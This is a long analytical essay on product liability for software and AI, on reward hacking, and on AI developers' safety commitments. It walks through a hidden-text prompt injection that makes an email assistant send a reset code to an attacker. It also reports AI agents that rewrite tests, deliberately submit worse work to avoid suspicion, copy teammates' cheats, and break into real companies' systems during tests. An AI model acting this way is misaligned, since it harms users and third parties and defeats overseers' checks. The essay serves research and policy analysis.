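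The Commission lost because it hadn't shown that British courts would read the law that way. But the Court interpreted the defence narrowly. The test is the most advanced knowledge anywhere, regardless of what the industry normally does or what the particular producer knows. The only exception is knowledge that wasn't accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, the Court's adviser in the case, gave the example of a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer might reasonably have missed.

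On this reading, few ordinary vulnerabilities would qualify. According to Holley, the best human researchers could have found even the 20-year-old flaw that AI found in Firefox. If so, the knowledge existed, but nobody had applied it to the right lines of code. A vendor could reply that a defect is discoverable only if someone could find it with a realistic amount of work. The Directive doesn't address how much effort the search would take, so courts will have to decide.

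The new defence refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or during the period in which" it was under the manufacturer's control. The preamble doesn't settle which one counts, because it gives both versions in one place and only the period of control in another. A court that chose the period of control would expect a vendor to keep up with new methods of finding flaws for as long as it could send out updates. The maker of a device that cannot receive updates would then have an odd advantage, because it wouldn't have to keep up with new methods after the sale.

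Member states may keep existing laws that deny producers the defence. They may introduce new ones only for particular kinds of product and for reasons of public interest such as health or security. A country could therefore remove the defence for AI assistants, but not for all products at once. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) lists nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Dutch government saw no sign that excluding it would be desirable, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*. Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to do so.

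Many countries are late in writing the Directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, found that less than four months before the deadline, three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public sign of progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden's new law is due to start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Victims in a late country will generally have to rely on its old law, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

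Even where the new rules are in force, they cover only products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.) Older programs stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products.

### Faults that people know about but cannot fix

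The development-risk defence doesn't cover a defect that people know about, even if nobody can remove it. In 2001 the High Court in London ruled on the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags did. The judge, Michael Burton, held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so once the danger was known, a producer could not use the defence even if it had no way to detect the virus in a particular bag.

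Burton also refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood because the public, unlike doctors, did not know of the risk. Fifteen years later, in a case about a broken hip implant, another English judge disagreed and thought that a court may consider how practical it would have been to make a product safer. Both judges were interpreting the "entitled to expect" test from 1985, which the new Directive keeps. If courts follow the later judgment, a producer could still escape liability for a fault that was hard to fix, because the court might find that the product was not defective.

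The Directive's list of exemptions does not include the cost of fixing a defect, so a vendor that leaves a known overflow in its code to save money cannot use that cost as a defence once a court finds the product defective.

### An assistant that obeys an email

AI assistants have a known weakness, called prompt injection, that nobody has managed to remove. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains a line of white text on a white background. The user can't see the line, but the assistant reads it. The line is an instruction to find the latest password-reset email and load a picture from an address on the attacker's server, with the reset code added to the end of the address. If the assistant obeys, its request for the picture sends the attacker the code.

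In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed a similar attack on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email could make the office assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that particular flaw and said no customers had been affected. The underlying weakness is harder to fix, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Databases once had a comparable problem, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

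Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way the database attack is. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams that target people. Experimental evidence supports this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their methods to each. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

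But a company can prevent many leaks without fixing the model. The programmer Simon Willison points out that an attacker can steal data only if the assistant can see private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a less drastic design called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the emails but cannot take any action, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before letting it leave. In a standard set of tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant.

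The fault therefore looks impossible to fix if it is described as the model's tendency to obey strangers. A victim's lawyer would instead describe it as the assistant's ability to leak information, which looks costly but possible to fix.

The victim has a good case that the assistant is defective. Anyone who sells a program for reading email knows that strangers send email, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company would reply that the public can't be entitled to expect something that experts have openly called impossible. That argument is stronger than it was for the blood service, since OpenAI has published its warning. But few users read such warnings, and a warning can't excuse an otherwise defective product. A court might well decide that people are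 entitled to expect an assistant not to send their reset codes to strangers, even if they can't expect a model never to make mistakes.

The victim of this leak would probably still get nothing under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A data leak is none of these, and neither a privacy violation nor a purely financial loss is enough for a claim on its own. If the hidden line had made the assistant delete the user's family photographs, the user could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed or the user also needed the files for work.

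People can claim compensation for data leaks under the EU's data protection law, but only if a company has broken that law. The law requires companies to provide appropriate security, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Leaks are the most likely harm from prompt injection, so liability for that harm depends on whether better protection was available at a reasonable price. Strict liability applies mainly to the less common cases in which an attack injures someone or destroys something.

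### What American courts ask

American courts usually look for a precaution that the defendant failed to take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios had lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. A radio could have picked up the weather forecast, but most tugs didn't carry one, so the owner could say that it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense, writing that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

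Software vendors could not defend themselves before such a judge by showing that their rivals were just as careless. But radios already existed in 1928 and were cheap, so the decision does not help a victim when nobody has invented a way to prevent the danger.

Modern rules on product design have the same limit. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states instead judge a design by what consumers expect, which is closer to the European test. States also differ on whether the state-of-the-art defence refers to what the industry usually did or to what was technically feasible.

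| State of the fault | EU Directive, if the product is defective | US states that require an alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could discover it | Producer is free of liability, unless the country has removed the defence | Usually no liability |
| People know of it, but nobody can fix it | Producer pays | Usually no liability for the design, but perhaps for a poor warning |
| People know of it, and the fix is costly | Producer pays | Producer pays if the fix was worth its cost |

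CaMeL would be useful evidence for an American victim, whose lawyer could argue that stopping the theft of private data is worth a drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks. The company would answer that a less capable assistant is a different product, and American courts are generally reluctant to treat a much less useful product as an alternative design.

It isn't settled whether American product liability law covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot maker Character.AI proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design. Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would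 protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish how their models work. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive it, while the centre-right considers the existing AI Act sufficient.

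### Using a dangerous product less

Making a producer pay for accidents can improve safety even when no further precaution would help, as the legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The number of accidents depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Courts that look for negligence examine how careful someone was, such as whether a driver was speeding, but mostly ignore whether the trip was worth making.

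Suppose that a producer has already taken every worthwhile precaution. Let s be how much of the product it supplies, B(s) its benefit from doing so, and L the expected harm per unit to other people. A careful producer owes nothing under a negligence rule, so it expands until one more unit brings no benefit, where

B′(s) = 0.

Under strict liability, it pays for the harm as well. It maximizes B(s) − sL, and so it stops earlier, where

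B′(s) = L.

If B(s) measures everyone's benefit, that is also the best amount for society. The product is as dangerous as before, but the producer supplies it only where its benefits outweigh the danger.

For example, an email assistant might cause an average of $5 of harm per user each year, whatever its maker does. Suppose the maker could sell it to four groups of a million people each, earning a yearly profit of $12, $7, $3 and $1 per user. Under a negligence rule, the maker sells to all four groups and makes $23 million, while other people lose $20 million. Under strict liability, it sells only to the first two. Its profit before compensation falls to $19 million, but the harm falls to $10 million, so the net benefit to everyone rises from $3 million to $9 million. The maker might instead keep all its customers but offer the riskiest functions only to those who value them most.

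Gordon and Loeb's model takes the information at risk as given, so if security is so hard that spending buys no protection, better incentives achieve nothing. Shavell's argument implies that incentives can still help, because companies can also reduce losses by exposing less information. For example, a company that can't protect an inbox can decide not to connect its assistant to one.

The argument depends on the harm falling on people who can't influence the sale. If users knew about the $5, they would pay $5 less for the assistant, and the maker would cut back without any law. In practice users can't judge the risk, and an inbox also contains messages from people who never chose the assistant. But Shavell also found that under strict liability, victims who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to reduce their own exposure, so a user might connect the assistant to every account.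 The Directive lets courts reduce the payment if the victim was at fault, but that mostly covers carelessness, such as not installing an update.

This effect is absent under American design rules when there is no alternative design, because the producer then owes nothing however much it sells. The European Directive keeps the effect for known faults, but its development-risk defence removes it for undiscoverable ones.

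### Whether the defence should exist

Supporters of the defence argue that liability can't make a company avoid a danger that nobody can discover. Shavell's effect is also weak here, because a producer that doesn't know of a defect can't estimate L, except perhaps by guessing from how often similar products have gone wrong. Liability would then work like a tax on all new products, including those that turn out to be safe.

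Insurers have a similar problem, since they have no record from which to price an unknown risk. Software makes the risk harder to insure because one flaw can harm every user at once. The Directive also forbids countries to cap a producer's liability. A large company might survive the resulting claims, but a start-up would go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

The main argument against the defence is that it rewards producers for not looking for defects. Suppose that a hidden defect will cause $10 million of harm, and that a $2 million research project has a 50% chance of revealing it, after which the company could fix it for $1 million. Without the defence, the research is worthwhile because it lowers the company's expected cost from $10 million to $7.5 million. That figure is the $2 million for research plus an equal chance of a $1 million repair or $10 million in compensation.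 With the defence, the company pays nothing if it does no research, and an expected $2.5 million if it does. So it doesn't do the research, and the victims bear the $10 million loss.

The Court of Justice's strict reading removes part of this problem. A company can't escape liability by failing to run tests that already exist, because the court assumes the company knows what the best scientists know. The incentive to stay ignorant remains only where discovering a fault would require new science, and even there universities or rivals might do the research. Most software flaws belong to familiar types that existing methods can reveal, so the defence should matter little for them. It could matter much more for AI systems, because their developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and much of the knowledge about these systems comes from the companies that would have to pay.

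Some writers doubt that software needs stronger liability. In *The Law and Economics of Software Security* (2006), Hahn and Layne-Farrar argued that many business users already had fairly strong reasons to take precautions, and that the data did not show every kind of security problem to be costly. They favoured collecting better data over broad regulation. Microsoft helped fund the article. Their point about businesses also applies less to this Directive, which compensates only individuals.

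### What the evidence can show

The new rules have not taken effect, so there are no results for software yet. Earlier changes in who pays for payment fraud pushed the worst banks to adopt known checks, but methods that worked were already available to those banks.

Research on other products suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how large the liability is. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs introduced more new products as those costs rose, while very high costs had the opposite effect. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in liability risk. After jaw implants failed in large numbers, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in them. DuPont and other suppliers then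 stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and invention in implants fell sharply. This is the reduction in activity that Shavell described, but it probably went too far, because the suppliers earned very little from implants and had no reason to consider how much patients benefited.

The effects of liability will be hard to measure by comparing European countries. Finland has no development-risk defence and Germany has one, but a software company normally sells the same program in both, so any improvement it makes for Finnish customers will protect German customers too. The European Commission has to evaluate the Directive by December 2030, including whether companies can still buy insurance. By then, the effects of liability will also be hard to separate from those of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

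The Act's first duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send fuller details within 72 hours. They must also send a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). These reports will add to what is known about vulnerabilities, and other producers will no longer be able to claim that this knowledge was beyond their reach.

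The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to make products that can receive security updates and, in most cases, support them for at least five years. That should remove most of the advantage that a device without updates might have under the Directive. Manufacturers must also ensure that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, where the product's risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. Taken literally, this would prevent the sale of an assistant vulnerable to prompt injection. A regulator is more likely to let a manufacturer sell one if the manufacturer has limited what the assistant can access and send.

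## Reward hacking: a fault AI developers have reason to remove

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task. It can drive customers away even when no law makes the developer pay for the fault. Someone who pays for an AI agent to repair a program has no use for a repair that only looks finished, and can take the work to a rival developer. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to stop reward hacking, and they have the money to work on it. If it persists despite their efforts, that is evidence that the problem is hard. In one way it is better evidence than the break-ins at well-motivated defenders, because no attacker's skill or persistence might explain the failure.

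### How a coding agent learns to cheat

Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The grader for a programming task often just runs tests. Suppose a customer returns an £80 coat bought at a 25% discount. The shop's program should refund £60 but refunds £80, so a test that expects 60 fails. An agent can correct the calculation, or open the test file and change the expected answer to 80. The test passes either way and the agent earns the same reward, but if the agent only changes the test, the shop still loses £20 on each such return. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) lists rewriting test files among the typical ways coding agents cheat.

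A simple model shows when training makes cheating more common. Let p be the share of honest attempts that pass, and c the share of cheating attempts that the developer catches and scores as failures. All the other cheats pass. If each round of training makes honest and cheating attempts more or less common in proportion to their average scores, it multiplies the odds of cheating by

(1 − c)/p.

Suppose honest attempts pass half the time and nobody checks for cheating. The odds of cheating then double every round, so an agent that starts by cheating in one attempt out of ten will cheat in more than 99% of them after ten rounds. If the developer catches 60% of cheats, the odds instead fall by a fifth each round, and cheating eventually disappears. But on a hard task where only 5% of honest attempts pass, the developer has to catch more than 95% of cheats. And if a faulty test makes the task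 impossible, honest attempts never score, so training rewards only the cheats that the developer misses.

Real training is less tidy, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training tasks that allow cheating, or that leave no honest way to succeed, cause a disproportionate share of its models' bad behaviour. Catching enough of the cheating gets harder as developers move to harder tasks, which supports the difficulty explanation. Removing broken tasks, however, mostly takes time and money.

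### What Anthropic has tried

Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. It has since moved from a few automatic detectors to an automated review of every training environment (a task with its tools and grader). In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of one. The model had also learned to raise its honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

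In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were repaired. Some faulty environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that faulty environments cause bad behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much the April clean-up helped, because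 a model trained on faulty environments alone is an extreme case.

Developers have other remedies. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a partial remedy, because the training can still have undesirable effects in other situations.

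They also collect findings from Anthropic's system cards for its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was taking account of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. As Claude Fable 5 was trained, its internal activity differed more between environments where cheating was easy and those where it was hard. Claude Mythos once obtained a task's answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These findings measure different things, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming rarer. But the independent evaluator METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Commercial motives had evidently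 not removed the fault from a recent model made by one of the richest developers.

### When good behaviour depends on the grader

A developer may be unable to tell whether it has removed the fault. A model that does what its developers intend will act the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to distinguish the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

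They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run and trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

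| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents described a conflict between the grader's preference and the leadership's because, if they had described only the grader's, a well-behaved model might have assumed that everyone else shared it. The researchers also ran the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more closely on average. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

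These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved better. The increase was also small and uneven on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That was a course project on one model, but it suggests reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

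If the o3 result applies to released models, testing for honesty has the same weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in testing for security. A good score may only show that the model expected a reward for honesty. Højmark and colleagues add that further training against bad behaviour might just teach a model more about what graders reward in particular settings. A developer could strongly want to remove the fault, pay for every available test, and still not know whether it had succeeded.

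### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could see a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted into the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

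Other models reacted in the same direction, though not to the same degree.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than its 7% when working alone, apparently because a sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

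Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents may take the record as permission to cheat, or they may learn from it a method that works. Both explanations are probably right, since a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

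Warnings helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent's warning, only 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. A warning takes very little effort, but it works badly if it comes too late. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the study's best evidence against the difficulty explanation, because it shows that at least one developer could already train a model not to cheat in this situation. If a rival's models still cheat, the rival may not have tried hard enough, much as Microsoft lacked login safeguards that its competitors had. But the study used only programming problems with one faulty test each. Vaid also mentions an experiment by other researchers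 in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a developer that does well in one setting may do badly in another.

### Graders and schedules that developers choose

On the opposing reading, developers' own choices cause part of this fault, because they affect both quantities in the formula for the odds of cheating. A developer can raise c by paying for better graders, or raise p by dropping tasks with hardly any honest solutions. Anthropic, which says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, could have produced fewer.

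Checking need not be expensive. Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments and an expert needs five hours, at $100 an hour, to examine each one. The review would cost $5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The delay may matter more, since competitors would keep releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic's month-long freeze shows that a developer can stop and check, and presumably it could have done so sooner. But money would not have removed every fault, because some of the people Anthropic employed to judge the warnings got them wrong.

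Sometimes the measure itself rewards behaviour the developer doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery and people in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

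OpenAI had already written down that its models should not flatter people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Flattery differs from the altered refund test because a user may enjoy it and come back for more, whereas the shop loses money when an agent cheats. A company that trains on its users' approval is training on something close to what sells the product. OpenAI doesn't say it added the ratings to increase sales, and a thumbs-down often does mean an answer was bad. Still, the company had a commercial reason to trust the users who liked the model over the experts who had doubts. Incentives also help explain why OpenAI quickly withdrew the model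 once the flattery had become a public embarrassment.

Flattery and cheating on programming tasks have both persisted. Incentives alone could explain the flattery, since customers like it. But customers hate the cheating, which gives developers a reason to remove it, so at least that part of the problem seems to be hard.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

Carelessness and misalignment can also combine in a single failure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

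Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

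The misconfiguration was ordinary carelessness. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test, and it has since added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. Those precautions required no new science. There was also an externality, because the models attacked organisations that had no part in the tests.

At first, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models had kept stating in their reasoning that everything was simulated. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at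 a time, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

That is an alignment failure, and effort has reduced it but not eliminated it. In a simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that more alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning, but it could not find a single root cause.

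As a rough estimate, the chance of an incident in a given test is the chance that the internet is open by mistake, multiplied by the chance that the model then does harm. Lowering the second of these from 80% to 30% cuts the risk by a little more than 60%. A second barrier that stopped nine out of ten escapes would cut it by 90%. The barrier is also better understood and probably easier to build, so for these tests the comparison supports the incentive explanation.

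But the barriers may not fail independently. Some of Anthropic's new monitors read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Developers also can't isolate an agent whose job is to use the internet. In ordinary work, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

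### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Reward hacking has a different origin from a software flaw. The overflow in Firefox was in lines a programmer wrote, so an engineer who found it could change them. Nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction telling the model to leave notes for a reviewer. Developers write the tasks and the graders, and training then strengthens whatever tends to go with a high score.

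Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it says that

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers contain a long disclaimer. These answers score 0.6 on average and the others 0.4, perhaps because careful answers tend to include disclaimers. The covariance between having a disclaimer and the reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. The share of answers with disclaimers therefore rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even if the grader ignored the disclaimers.

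*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea in a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on each action's quality. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it spread during training when it tended to go with high quality and became rarer when it tended to go with low quality.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring such pressures in real training. These measurements would help developers find out which pressures make a bad trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking. Editing one kind of test file raises reward on only a few tasks, whereas working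 out what the grader rewards can raise it on all of them. If this hypothesis is right, adding more kinds of task to get rid of narrow tricks could encourage reward-seeking.

Correcting the behaviour afterwards can teach a model to hide it. Vaid describes an experiment in which researchers made the training reward depend partly on a monitor that read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A fall in detected cheating after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model cheats less.

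## Safety commitments at competing AI developers

Customers who catch an AI agent cheating can switch to another developer. They have much less reason to switch over the risk that a model might one day help somebody make a biological weapon, since most of the victims would be strangers. For such risks, AI companies have relied heavily on voluntary promises, and since 2023 they have loosened several of them. This fits the incentive explanation, because a company that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't.

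### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned that account into a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

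Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

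With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own project riskier. Teams take more care when they mind losing less. Halving e, which measures how much they mind, raises two teams to complete safety and five teams to 2/5.

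When teams know one another's capabilities, a closer race is more dangerous, because the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a rival gains nothing from the leader's success and will give up all its own safety to win, so the leader loses the race if its safety exceeds its lead. A lead of 0.5 then leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

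Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model leaves out governments, customers and the losses of everyone outside the race. It also assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, which is false if the difficulty explanation is right. Suppose nobody knows how to get s above 0.6. A single team with no rivals would then still face a 40% chance of disaster. Two teams would choose 0.5 as before, so competition would add only 10 percentage points to the risk, compared with 40 for five teams.

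### Promises that changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the policy's most notable promise as a commitment to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for them. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

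OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. The table lists some ways the two companies later loosened their policies. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the change list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For February 2026, that list includes only a comprehensive rewrite, so the reason shown in the table comes from the policy's introduction, and the dropped promise comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI.

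| Date | Change | Reason given | Did it mention competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the interval between full tests of its models to six months | Rushed tests were worse | No |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for each safety level one level in advance | Needless complexity | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The rival would have changed the overall risk | Yes |
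| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | They add little to the risks at that level | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | A company that stops alone may make the world less safe | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must show the full version of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Some of the information is too sensitive | No |

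OpenAI's clause about rivals required it to confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

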